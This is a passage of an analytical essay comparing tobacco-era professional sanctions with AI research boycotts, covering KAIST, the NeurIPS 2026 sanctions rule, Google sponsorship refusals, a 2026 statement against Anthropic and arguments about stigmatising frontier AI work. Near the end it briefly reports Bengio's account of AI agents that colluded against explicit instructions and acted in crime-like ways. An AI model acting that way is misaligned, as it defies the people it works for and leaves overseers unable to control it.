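The Federal Trade Commission's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023) gives the major manufacturers' US sales for every year since 1963. Sales peaked at 636.5 billion cigarettes in 1981 and fell to 173.5 billion by 2022. The table shows how quickly they fell in different periods.

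| Period | What marks its start and end | Average yearly change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 to 1995 | Peak sales to the first journal ban | −2.0% |
| 1995 to 1998 | First journal ban to the settlement | −1.7% |
| 1998 to 1999 | The year after the settlement | −10.3% |
| 1999 to 2010 | To *PLoS Medicine*'s ban | −3.3% |
| 2010 to 2022 | Most of the later sanctions | −4.0% |

Sales fell slightly more slowly after the American Thoracic Society's ban than before it. They fell faster after 2010, but taxes also rose, e-cigarettes spread and much else changed in those years, so the table can't show whether the journals contributed. A rule about papers is also unlikely to have a visible effect on sales within a year or two.

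Price rises fit the figures much better. The two steepest falls on record came in 1999, after manufacturers raised prices by about 45 cents a pack to pay for the settlement, and in 2009, when the federal tax rose by 62 cents. The 1999 figure probably exaggerates the effect on smokers, because the Department of Agriculture estimated that consumption fell by only about 6.5% that year. Wholesalers may have been selling stock they had bought before the price rise.

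The settlement still doesn't explain most of the later decline. The American Museum of Tort Law's *'98 Tobacco Settlement* credits it with sweeping changes to smoking rates, which have fallen by nearly half since. But cigarette sales were already falling by about 1.9% a year between 1981 and 1998. If that trend had continued, sales would have fallen to about 289 billion cigarettes by 2022, which accounts for roughly 60% of the drop since 1998. The rest is the combined effect of the settlement, taxes, smoke-free laws, e-cigarettes and possibly sanctions, and some of these were already contributing to the earlier trend.

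The evidence from smoking rates is similar. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 9.1% in 2025. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026) credits taxes, smoke-free laws, public education and help with quitting, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. It doesn't mention professional sanctions, though the group has good reason to praise them.

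The settlement restricted outdoor advertising, and the companies' spending on it dropped from $295 million in 1998 to $9 million in 2000. But their total marketing budget rose from $6.7 billion to $9.6 billion over the same period and reached $15.1 billion in 2003, mostly for cigarette discounts. Legal bans on one kind of marketing have the same weakness as journal bans on one kind of paper, because companies can move their money elsewhere.

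Some people also doubt the companies' talk of leaving cigarettes behind. *United States* (2026), a summary by the campaign group Generation Without Tobacco of a study by Levy, Travis and Cummings, reports that American manufacturers are adding new ways into nicotine addiction while still marketing cigarettes.

### Scientists as witnesses and advisers

Sanctions could have worked less directly, by depriving tobacco companies of scientists who would speak for them in court or to lawmakers. This could have worked only if research grants supplied such scientists and sanctions reduced the supply.

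There is good evidence that research funding helped supply the industry with witnesses. Kessler's opinion has a section on "witness development", and Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her finding that industry lawyers subsidised witnesses with research grants, paid them "enormous fees" and often hid the relationship. A grant from the Center for Indoor Air Research could therefore help the companies even if the study it paid for never appeared in a good journal.

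There is little sign that sanctions reduced the supply of tobacco-funded research or testimony. The American Thoracic Society's rule kept tobacco-funded papers out of two journals, but the scientists who wrote them could still testify. The release of internal documents probably did more to discredit company witnesses, because opposing lawyers could show a jury who had paid them. The settlement then closed two of the organizations that had paid them.

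The companies could also look for experts in fields that a medical journal's ban doesn't affect, such as history. Robert Proctor, a historian who has testified against them, describes how they hired historians to tell juries that the public had long known smoking was dangerous, so smokers had chosen the risk. Other historians testified against the companies, including Allan Brandt, who wrote *The Cigarette Century* and was a government witness in the racketeering case.

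Official committees are a better test of exclusion. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, kept company scientists off its committee on harm reduction. *Tobacco Company Efforts* describes how Philip Morris used a law firm and a lobbying firm to gain access to the committee by other means. In January 2000 the study director invited three cigarette companies to discuss what scientific information they could provide. One of the institute's peer reviewers was a lawyer from Covington & Burling, the firm that had managed the Japanese spousal study.

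Canada had let company scientists join two similar committees in the 1990s. Three of the ten members in 1996 worked for tobacco companies. The Canadian reports printed the industry's minority opinions directly below the majority's conclusions, and the chair noted "major disagreement" about whether nicotine was addictive.

So exclusion may keep a company's dissent out of an official report even when the company still takes part in the discussion. This is the best evidence for the indirect route, but it comes from only three committees in two countries. The Institute of Medicine was also applying an ordinary conflict-of-interest rule, which it would presumably have applied to drug companies too.

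### Whether sanctions merely followed the lawsuits

A sceptic could go further and say that litigation changed the companies and the professions then sided with the winners. Much of the record fits this. Most of the sanctions came after the 1998 settlement, and editors and researchers justified them with documents that lawsuits had released. The settlement required the companies to keep those documents online at their own expense until 2010, and the racketeering order extended the requirement to 2016.

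The settlement also funded an organisation that later encouraged sanctions. The companies had to give a new national foundation $25 million a year for ten years, plus $1.45 billion for public education, before adjustments. The foundation became the American Legacy Foundation, whose grant condition against tobacco money started the dispute at the University of California.

But the sceptic's account leaves out why the lawsuits began to succeed. For decades, cigarette companies had defeated smokers in court by arguing that smoking was a free choice. Aranda and colleagues attribute the change in the 1990s to growing agreement about the health effects, which undermined that defence. Scientists had produced that agreement, and they probably did more to change the companies by studying smoking and testifying about it than by refusing to print the companies' papers.

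American lawsuits also cannot explain why smoking declined in other countries. Britain had no comparable settlement, yet its adult smoking rate fell from about 45% in 1974 to about 12% in 2023. It did have high cigarette taxes and, from 2007, nationwide smoke-free laws.

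## Boycotts and publication refusals in AI research

AI researchers have used sanctions only a handful of times, usually against a single laboratory, paper or company. No lawsuit has released the targets' internal files, as lawsuits did with the tobacco companies, so outsiders have to judge these cases from public statements and what the targets did next. The clearest case is a five-day boycott of a South Korean university.

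### The boycott of KAIST

On 20 February 2018, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a state-run university, opened a military AI research centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Jun reported in *Project launched at Korean institute to develop AI weapons* that 25 KAIST researchers would take part and that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Fortune (2018) cites local reports that the centre aimed to finish software for missiles, armed drones and uncrewed submarines by the end of 2018.

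In March the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) wrote to South Korea's foreign minister to ask whether the centre at KAIST intended to develop fully autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, organised a stronger protest. On 4 April more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott of the whole university. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reprints their letter. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join any project that involved it until its president promised that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". They said they had already asked for such assurances without success.

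The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, but nobody from a South Korean institution. Most signatories probably gave up little, because few professors in Iceland or Slovenia would have had a KAIST project to cancel. KAIST had more to lose. It ranked 95th in the world at the time, and Walsh called it "the MIT of Korea", according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018).

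KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, answered within a day that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. Walsh thought this left "some questions unanswered" and wanted to consult the other signatories (Crowder, 2018). Shin also promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. On 9 April the 56 signatories called off the boycott.

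One reason the boycott ended so quickly is that its demand was easy to meet. Shin only had to make a promise, which the signatories had more or less worded for him, and they didn't ask for inspections or reports afterwards. The signatories also had in mind a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, which opened in Geneva on the day the boycott ended. Walsh had hoped the boycott would "add urgency to the discussions" there.

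### What KAIST gave up

Shin's denial implied that the researchers had misunderstood the centre's plans, but *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018) gives several reasons to doubt this. The February press release had announced that the centre was joining the competition to develop autonomous arms. Hanwha Systems' chief executive had talked about combining AI with existing "weapons systems". After the boycott began, KAIST described its partner as an "IT firm" and removed the news of the centre's opening from its website without explanation.

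However, the centre's four main projects were a command system, a flight training system, a method for tracking objects, and navigation for an unmanned submarine. None of these is a weapon that picks its own targets, though at least two would be useful in one. The line about autonomous arms may have been a publicist's exaggeration. Most likely, KAIST planned military AI that someone could later build into a weapon, and had not committed to how much control a human would keep.

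If that's right, the boycott made KAIST rule out one use of its work but not give up any projects. On the day of Shin's denial, the university said it would continue its defence research and its work with Hanwha. Discover therefore overstated the threat's effect in its headline, *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*.

KAIST has continued to do military work, much of it with Hanwha companies:

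- In 2021 it joined Hanwha Systems in a consortium to develop unmanned submarines that search in swarms. Woo, in *Hanwha Systems Begins Development of 'Swarm Search Autonomous Unmanned Submarine'*, presents them as a tool for rescues at sea.
- In the same year, as KAIST's security and defence institute records, the university signed agreements with Hanwha on a space research centre and with the air force.
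- In 2023 Hanwha Aerospace opened a laboratory at KAIST to help unmanned military vehicles find their way across rough ground, according to Asia Economy's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*.
- KAIST's *Prof. David Hyunchul Shim's Team Successfully Demonstrates Naval Vessel Steering* describes a humanoid robot that took the helm of a navy ship.

These projects seem compatible with Shin's promise, because none of them, as described, involves a machine that decides whom to attack. Walsh himself accepted some military uses of AI, such as clearing minefields. But a vehicle that can navigate by itself is a large part of an autonomous weapon, and a company could add the rest without KAIST. It's unclear what the 2018 centre went on to build. The promise may have kept KAIST's researchers away from targeting software, but outsiders can't confirm that, and the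 signatories had arranged no way to check.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott an entire university over one laboratory. A KAIST researcher who worked on medical imaging had as little to do with Hanwha's weapons as Wytse van den Bosch had to do with Philip Morris International's cigarettes. However, boycotting the whole university gave its president, Shin, who could speak for the centre, a reason to respond. The boycott lasted only five days, so it probably did little harm to uninvolved researchers. If Shin had refused to answer, the signatories would have had to decide how long they would shun colleagues who had done nothing wrong.

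### IEEE, NeurIPS and US sanctions law

Two professional bodies have restricted AI researchers because of who employed them, as SRNT did with tobacco company staff. But both bodies were trying to comply with US law, and neither had judged the researchers' work dangerous. These cases are useful mainly for showing what can happen when the people a profession excludes can go elsewhere.

In May 2019 the US government put the Chinese technology company Huawei on a trade blacklist. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international society based in New York that publishes many computing journals, then told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review papers. A professor at Peking University resigned from IEEE editorial boards in protest, and the China Computer Federation suspended its dealings with IEEE's Communications Society. IEEE lifted the restriction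 within days, after the US Commerce Department clarified what the rules required.

IEEE's journals had faced a similar problem before. In 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

On 23 March 2026, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most important in AI, published a handbook that barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook mistakenly linked to a government search tool that covered many more organisations than the law obliged the conference to exclude. They included Huawei, a former sponsor, and dozens of other Chinese organisations.

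Researchers objected almost at once. On 26 March Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore whom the rule did not affect, refused to review papers for NeurIPS. The next day the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists, announced a boycott. The Standard reports that CAST stopped funding travel to the conference and would no longer count NeurIPS papers as research output in its funding programmes.

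The conference reversed the rule on the same day, four days after publishing it. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to restrict anyone more than the law required. The new link led to a narrower list, which The Wire China describes as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

Even after the apology, CAST kept its decision not to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work. Some Chinese researchers turned down invitations to help oversee the reviewing. A Chinese scientist who used to do that job told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers because they feared that submitting would seem "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. CAST and other national bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make the conferences more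 competitive.

The break was partial. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the organising committee, wrote, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others," but was still on the committee at the time. The committee also includes a researcher from Peking University. One measure of the boycott could be the change in the number of Chinese papers between the 2025 conference, when China overtook the United States as the largest source of papers, and the December 2026 conference. A fall would be hard to interpret, though, because one study of 1.4 million publications found that AI collaboration between the two countries had already peaked in 2019.

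The Chinese boycott was probably only one reason for the reversal. Researchers elsewhere had protested before CAST acted, and the organisers seem to have been glad to correct a rule they hadn't intended. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called the original policy "pointless and self-destructive". The policy had few defenders, whereas many SRNT members wanted tobacco companies kept out.

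Still, CAST had leverage over NeurIPS that tobacco company scientists never had over SRNT. It pays for travel, influences careers and can help build rival conferences. SRNT lost very little by refusing industry-funded papers, which were already rare in its journal. NeurIPS would lose its largest group of contributors if Chinese authors left, and they could continue the same research at home.

### Refusing research because of its content

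NeurIPS refuses some work because of its purpose. Its code of ethics bars research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems" and work that facilitates illegal activity. NeurIPS can withdraw a paper that breaks the code, even after publication, and can inform the authors' institutions. For most other harms, such as security holes or discrimination, it mainly asks authors to consider or disclose the risk.

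The weapons rule is narrow because much military research has some other primary goal. A paper on KAIST's submarine navigation would presumably pass, since its main aim would be navigation. The code also has no rule against making a general-purpose model more capable, so frontier AI work doesn't violate it, even if critics think the work is very dangerous.

NeurIPS would find it difficult to exclude the companies that do this work. Its 2026 organising committee includes people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA. In 1990, the World Conference on Tobacco or Health could bar cigarette company staff and still admit most people in its field.

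Researchers have also tried to stop the publication of a particular paper. In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could predict from a photo of a person's face whether they were likely to be a criminal. The university claimed 80% accuracy and no racial bias, and said Springer Nature would publish the research. In June a group called the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter, *Abolish the #TechToPrisonPipeline*, asking Springer Nature to withdraw any offer to publish the paper and all publishers to refuse similar studies. More than 2,000 people signed the letter.

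Springer Nature replied that the paper had been submitted to a conference whose proceedings it planned to publish, and that reviewers had rejected the paper. The letter may therefore have had no effect on this paper, though the publicity may have made other publishers more careful.

The letter's signatories objected to the research question itself, which sets their argument apart from the usual case against tobacco-funded papers. Arrests and convictions partly reflect whom the police stop and whom the courts punish, so a program trained on those records learns these patterns along with anything it learns about crime. Better methods or a different funder wouldn't fix this, and the signatories would have objected just as much if an unpaid academic with no conflicts of interest had asked the question.

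Whether the data could ever support the conclusion is a clearer test for editors than a general worry that research is dangerous, because reviewers can check it. The test would help little with frontier AI work, because critics of that work mostly fear that the methods will succeed.

### Groups that turned down Google's money

AI researchers have refused company money too, though the best-known refusals were over how Google treated its researchers. In March 2021 the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which covers the social effects of AI, suspended Google as a sponsor. Google had just fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru. Gebru had left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

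Two months later, three groups that support under-represented AI researchers also announced that they would take no more money from Google: Queer in AI, Widening NLP, and Black in AI, which Gebru had co-founded.

These refusals followed a request from Google that a paper about the risks of a technology it was developing be withdrawn, or that its employees' names be removed from it. This is much milder than what the cigarette companies did, but it raises the same worry as in the tobacco funding bans, that a company will control what its scientists publish about its products.

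The refusals don't seem to have hurt Google much. Neither Gebru nor Mitchell got her job back, and the sponsorship was a tiny expense for Google. The groups, which had far smaller budgets, presumably felt the loss more. They may have thought it worthwhile anyway because, like the *PLoS Medicine* editors, they did not want to help a company's reputation.

### The 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a large group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners condemned the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". They also say it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, although it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation.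 They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

The organiser was the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. In Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a press release, it described itself as joining a coalition, but in its newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, wrote that it had led the effort. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, sets out its more detailed charges:

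- Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it.
- In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The dispute over lobbying had grown a month earlier, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a rival bill and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a defence by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the draft put ideas the company had promoted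 for months into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted.

More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. They included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, two Nobel laureates, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything". Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, signed, as did the leaders of PauseAI, who want to stop it.

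The breadth of the coalition makes the statement harder to dismiss as one faction's complaint, but it probably also explains why the signatories ask for so little. They say that "we must reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power, but they don't pledge to refuse its jobs, money or papers. They also set no condition that Anthropic could meet, whereas KAIST's president knew exactly what to promise. Anthropic's executives could not satisfy both Verdon and PauseAI. The statement is therefore an attempt to stigmatise a company, and would become a community sanction only if professional bodies acted on it.

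The signatories also had little to withhold from Anthropic directly. None of those named on the statement's website lists a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so none was threatening to leave one. Several run their own AI companies, which gives Anthropic's defenders a reason to question their motives, but most of the others are academics or campaigners with no obvious commercial interest.

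A fairer objection is that the statement singles out Anthropic, even though its introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence. The signatories' reason is that only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company. That may justify calling it hypocritical, but a company can avoid that charge by making fewer promises about safety, which most of the signatories presumably don't want.

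Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The spokesperson also pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the statement's organisers think Anthropic has weakened. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, thinks the company's safety policies always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current chatbots.

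Investors don't seem to have been deterred. Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November raised more than $81 billion, the most of any company's, and valued it at $1.5 trillion. The statement had been public for only a day, so this was a poor test of its influence. If it has an effect, it is more likely to be on scientists deciding where to work. Someone could look for that by tracking how many turn down Anthropic's job offers and comparing the change with that at OpenAI and Google.

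On 30 November, twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. There is no good evidence that the statement caused the delay. Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan had already joined more than 1,000 AI workers in backing an international effort to find ways to slow frontier AI development, as City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reported in September. Amodei had also published an essay on pacing AI development by 20 October, when Cimino's defence of the draft bill mentioned it.

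Critics are more likely to have influenced the draft bill. *Politico* published it on 16 October, AI safety advocates attacked it over the weekend, and by 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The critics objected to specific provisions that the company could change, and did so four weeks before the statement appeared.

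## Which tobacco lessons apply to AI work

Because there have been so few AI boycotts, people who want more of them often argue from tobacco. The comparison fits some kinds of AI work much better than others. It started with a fairly narrow complaint that technology companies pay many of the academics who study the harm those companies' products do.

### Big Tobacco and Big Tech

The best-known version of the argument is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021). The title is a play on Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris secretly looked for European scientists who might testify against rules on secondhand smoke. *The Grey Hoodie Project* draws on the literature on tobacco to list four things that cigarette companies got by funding universities: a responsible public image, influence over the universities' events and decisions, influence over scientists' research questions,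 and a way to find friendly academics. It then looks for examples of each among 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

Some of the matches are close. Leaked documents show that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and required researchers on certain topics to consult its policy and public relations teams. Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning the funding. But anyone who searches 14 huge companies for four broad tactics will find some examples. The studies of Philip Morris Japan and of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World had the same weakness. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they can't show intent without internal documents.

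Their figures on faculty funding are more useful. They read the websites and CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and recorded whether each had ever received a grant or award from one of the 14 companies. They also recorded whether each had ever had any financial tie to the companies, including a doctoral fellowship, internship or past job.

| Faculty | Direct company funding, where known | Any financial tie, where known |
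|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure, though often quoted, is the least informative number in the table. A summer internship twenty years ago is enough to count as a tie. The method also favours finding ties, because a sparse website that mentions one Google award counts as a yes, while a sparse website that mentions none probably counts as unknown. Of the 267 computer scientists, 118 had published too little for a verdict on direct funding. The true share with direct funding could therefore be anywhere from 29%, if none of them had company money, to 73%, if all of them did.

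The companies also don't seem to have targeted ethicists, who were no more likely than other AI faculty to have received direct funding. That makes a deliberate campaign to buy off critics less likely, though a professor who depends on Google for a robotics grant may still hesitate to criticise Google.

Abdalla and Abdalla concede that the four universities are elite, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. They also concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is much easier to point to a smoker's death than to show that a recommendation algorithm has damaged democracy. They admit that they chose tobacco partly for its shock value. Academics who read early drafts couldn't see how funding might sway research and trusted peer review to deal with it, but the mention of cigarettes produced a "negative gut reaction" that made them think harder.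 Disgust at cigarette makers isn't evidence about Google, though the comparison probably does make readers think harder about funding.

### Company ties that papers don't mention

Later researchers have measured ties to industry in more detail. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some of their sister journals. They checked whether any author had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover. They found such a tie for 49% of the articles, but a reader could have spotted one in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

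The definition is broad enough to include an academic who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher, even if the new article is about Twitter. Past collaboration was the most common tie, and many authors may not have thought of it as a competing interest. But the search also missed a lot of company funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked their method against the CVs of academic editors at the journals, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company funded those editors.

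A third of the editors had company ties too, which none of the published papers mentioned. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a company tie. That estimate is less certain, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

They also found that company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and scarce in research on how the platforms themselves behave. Philip Morris's Israeli study of young women smokers similarly left out advertising. As with tobacco, the data can't show whether the companies steered researchers toward studying users or picked researchers who already preferred to.

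*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) counted author affiliations in 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. At least one author worked for a company in 27.65% of the papers, and in more than a third of those from 2024. The papers listed these ties openly, but a count of affiliations wouldn't include grants or consulting fees. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which publishes the papers, doesn't require authors to state their conflicts of interest.

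Undisclosed ties have also turned up in the debate over AI laws. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, looked at an article by 17 researchers who wanted strong evidence before governments commit to strict AI rules. Five of them had company positions that the article didn't mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded technology companies. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations.

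None of these studies compares the conclusions of company-tied and independent researchers, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking. So there is good evidence that technology researchers have many company ties and disclose them badly, but much less evidence of how far those ties change their findings. Requiring disclosure and checking it would be a sensible first step. Medical journals tried this for years before they refused papers because of their funding, and much of AI publishing hasn't yet tried disclosure.

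### The case for stigma

People who fear frontier AI work usually want more than disclosure. Some hope for moral stigma, a widespread feeling that the work is shameful. Unlike a community sanction, stigma works through friends, parents, investors and job applicants.

Advocates of stigmatizing AI work expect stigma to deprive AI companies of what they need. Talented people would choose another field, investors with ethical rules would sell, and suppliers would worry about being associated with the companies. Laws would then be easier to pass, just as bans on chemical weapons and human cloning were easier to pass after the public came to find those things repugnant. Advocates also think that losing status would hurt AI researchers deeply because they are used to admiration. Some would stigmatize only people who build frontier models, and not, for example, an engineer who works on self-driving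 cars.

Tobacco is in part a discouraging precedent for norms on AI work, because cigarette companies can still hire good scientists after decades of stigma. Human cloning isn't a close match for AI either, because it never offered the prospect of comparable profits.

Milder forms of persuasion are also possible. In an October 2026 open letter to the researchers he had trained, Bengio (2026) asked those who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. He said that he wasn't judging people who stay and that there are real reasons to stay. He also admitted that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he "couldn't face the fact" that his own work could do harm. If other researchers are like him, shaming them may just make them argue harder, and an appeal from a respected teacher may work better, though nobody has tested either approach.

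### Benefits, replacements and careful people

The *PLoS Medicine* editors could say that tobacco has no possible health benefit, but nobody can say that about AI. Advocates of stigma fairly answer that the enormous benefits people expect from future AI are speculative, but they can't then treat speculative harms as settled. A sick person who might gain from a better diagnostic system also has a stake in whether AI work is stigmatized, much as smokers had a stake in the quitting studies that universities refused tobacco money for.

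The common objection that a company will hire another engineer if one refuses a job is weak, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A company that offers someone a job probably expects that person to do it better than the next candidate, and the high salaries suggest that good candidates are scarce.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply for 100 jobs, and half of them withdraw on principle. The company can still fill every job, but it loses about half the people it would have picked and has to hire down to roughly the 200th-best of the original applicants. Stigma would therefore lower the quality of a company's staff, or raise their pay, long before it left jobs unfilled.

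A bigger worry is that stigma would work best on the researchers who take the danger seriously. Someone who thinks the danger is nonsense won't feel guilty about the job. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 would object to a dangerous release, and stigma persuades half of those 200 to leave but only 5% of the others. The company loses 14% of its researchers, and the share who would object falls from 20% to about 12%.

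Some worried people leave even without a stigma against AI work. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Jacob Coxon left the company that September after four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he needed to stay six months to own any of his shares, so he lost them all by leaving.

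Coxon's departure probably had some benefits for safety, though. His resignation post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios interviewed him. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees had publicly confirmed some of what he said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. Somebody who had refused to join Anthropic couldn't have described what its staff believe. Jeffrey Wigand was likewise a valuable witness against Brown & Williamson because he had worked there.

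It is also unclear how much careful people achieve by staying. 80,000 Hours thinks some safety jobs at AI companies are among the best for reducing the risk of catastrophe, because staff get stronger models, more computing power and better information. But it doubts that changing a company's culture is a good main reason to join, and warns that ordinary social pressure may make newcomers less worried. Bengio thinks the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough.

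A blanket stigma would apply to people like Joe Carlsmith, who supports restraint in building more capable AI but joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help decide how its Claude models should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gives his reasons. Exempting him would require outsiders to tell safety work from capability work, and the two overlap. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made them easier to control, but also made them more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. A boundary this vague would probably frighten young researchers, as the quarrels in the nicotine research society frightened its trainees.

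### Companies that don't need the journals

Industry-funded papers made up only about 2% of SRNT's journal when the society banned them. In AI, Bosten and Kleinberg found that nearly 28% of papers had a company author, and about nine in ten of those also had an author from outside industry. A conference that refused papers with company authors would turn away thousands of university researchers along with the companies.

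Technology companies could continue their AI work despite professional sanctions. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that these companies employ large teams of scientists, with budgets far larger than those of the best-funded university laboratories and no duty to share their findings.

Still, these companies keep sending papers to conferences, so they must benefit. Perhaps their scientists like to publish and would be harder to hire if they couldn't. Companies also can't produce independent approval themselves. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this is a large part of why companies fund academics, whose work looks more legitimate than in-house research. AI researchers therefore have more leverage when they withhold their labour or endorsement than when they refuse the companies' papers.

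### Harms that haven't happened yet

The evidence that smoking kills was overwhelming by 1995, when the first medical journals refused tobacco-funded papers, but the worst harms expected from frontier AI are still forecasts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that the present course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and that governments should prepare an international halt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, think that putting a probability on such risks is meaningless because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions."

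Casper and colleagues answer that demanding proof first is an old way to delay action. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare this with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill. They also mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after nine successful launches had made engineers less careful.

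The tobacco parallel is weaker than it looks. Congress had plenty of evidence about smoking by 1965, so the doctor who asked for more was wrong. Someone who asks for evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe may be stalling, or may be right that the evidence is thin. Casper and colleagues want rules that make companies reveal more about their systems, so that everyone has better evidence later. They don't use the parallel to defend drastic measures.

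AI researchers could apply the same principle by sanctioning companies that conceal incidents or block outside study. Even people who disagree completely about the risk of human extinction from AI could support this.

Some loss of control has also already happened. Bengio, who briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents, describes agents that colluded against explicit instructions and did things that would be crimes if a person did them. This is good evidence that companies sometimes fail to control their systems, but not that these failures will lead to a catastrophe. Researchers can act together before a harm occurs, as they did when they boycotted KAIST, but that boycott concerned a kind of weapon that many of them already opposed.

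### Evaluators who need permission

Epidemiologists didn't need Philip Morris's permission to recruit smokers, ask what they smoked and track their health. A chemist could buy a packet of cigarettes and measure the smoke. But an outsider who wants to test an unreleased AI model, or see how a company monitors its AI agents, needs the company's permission.

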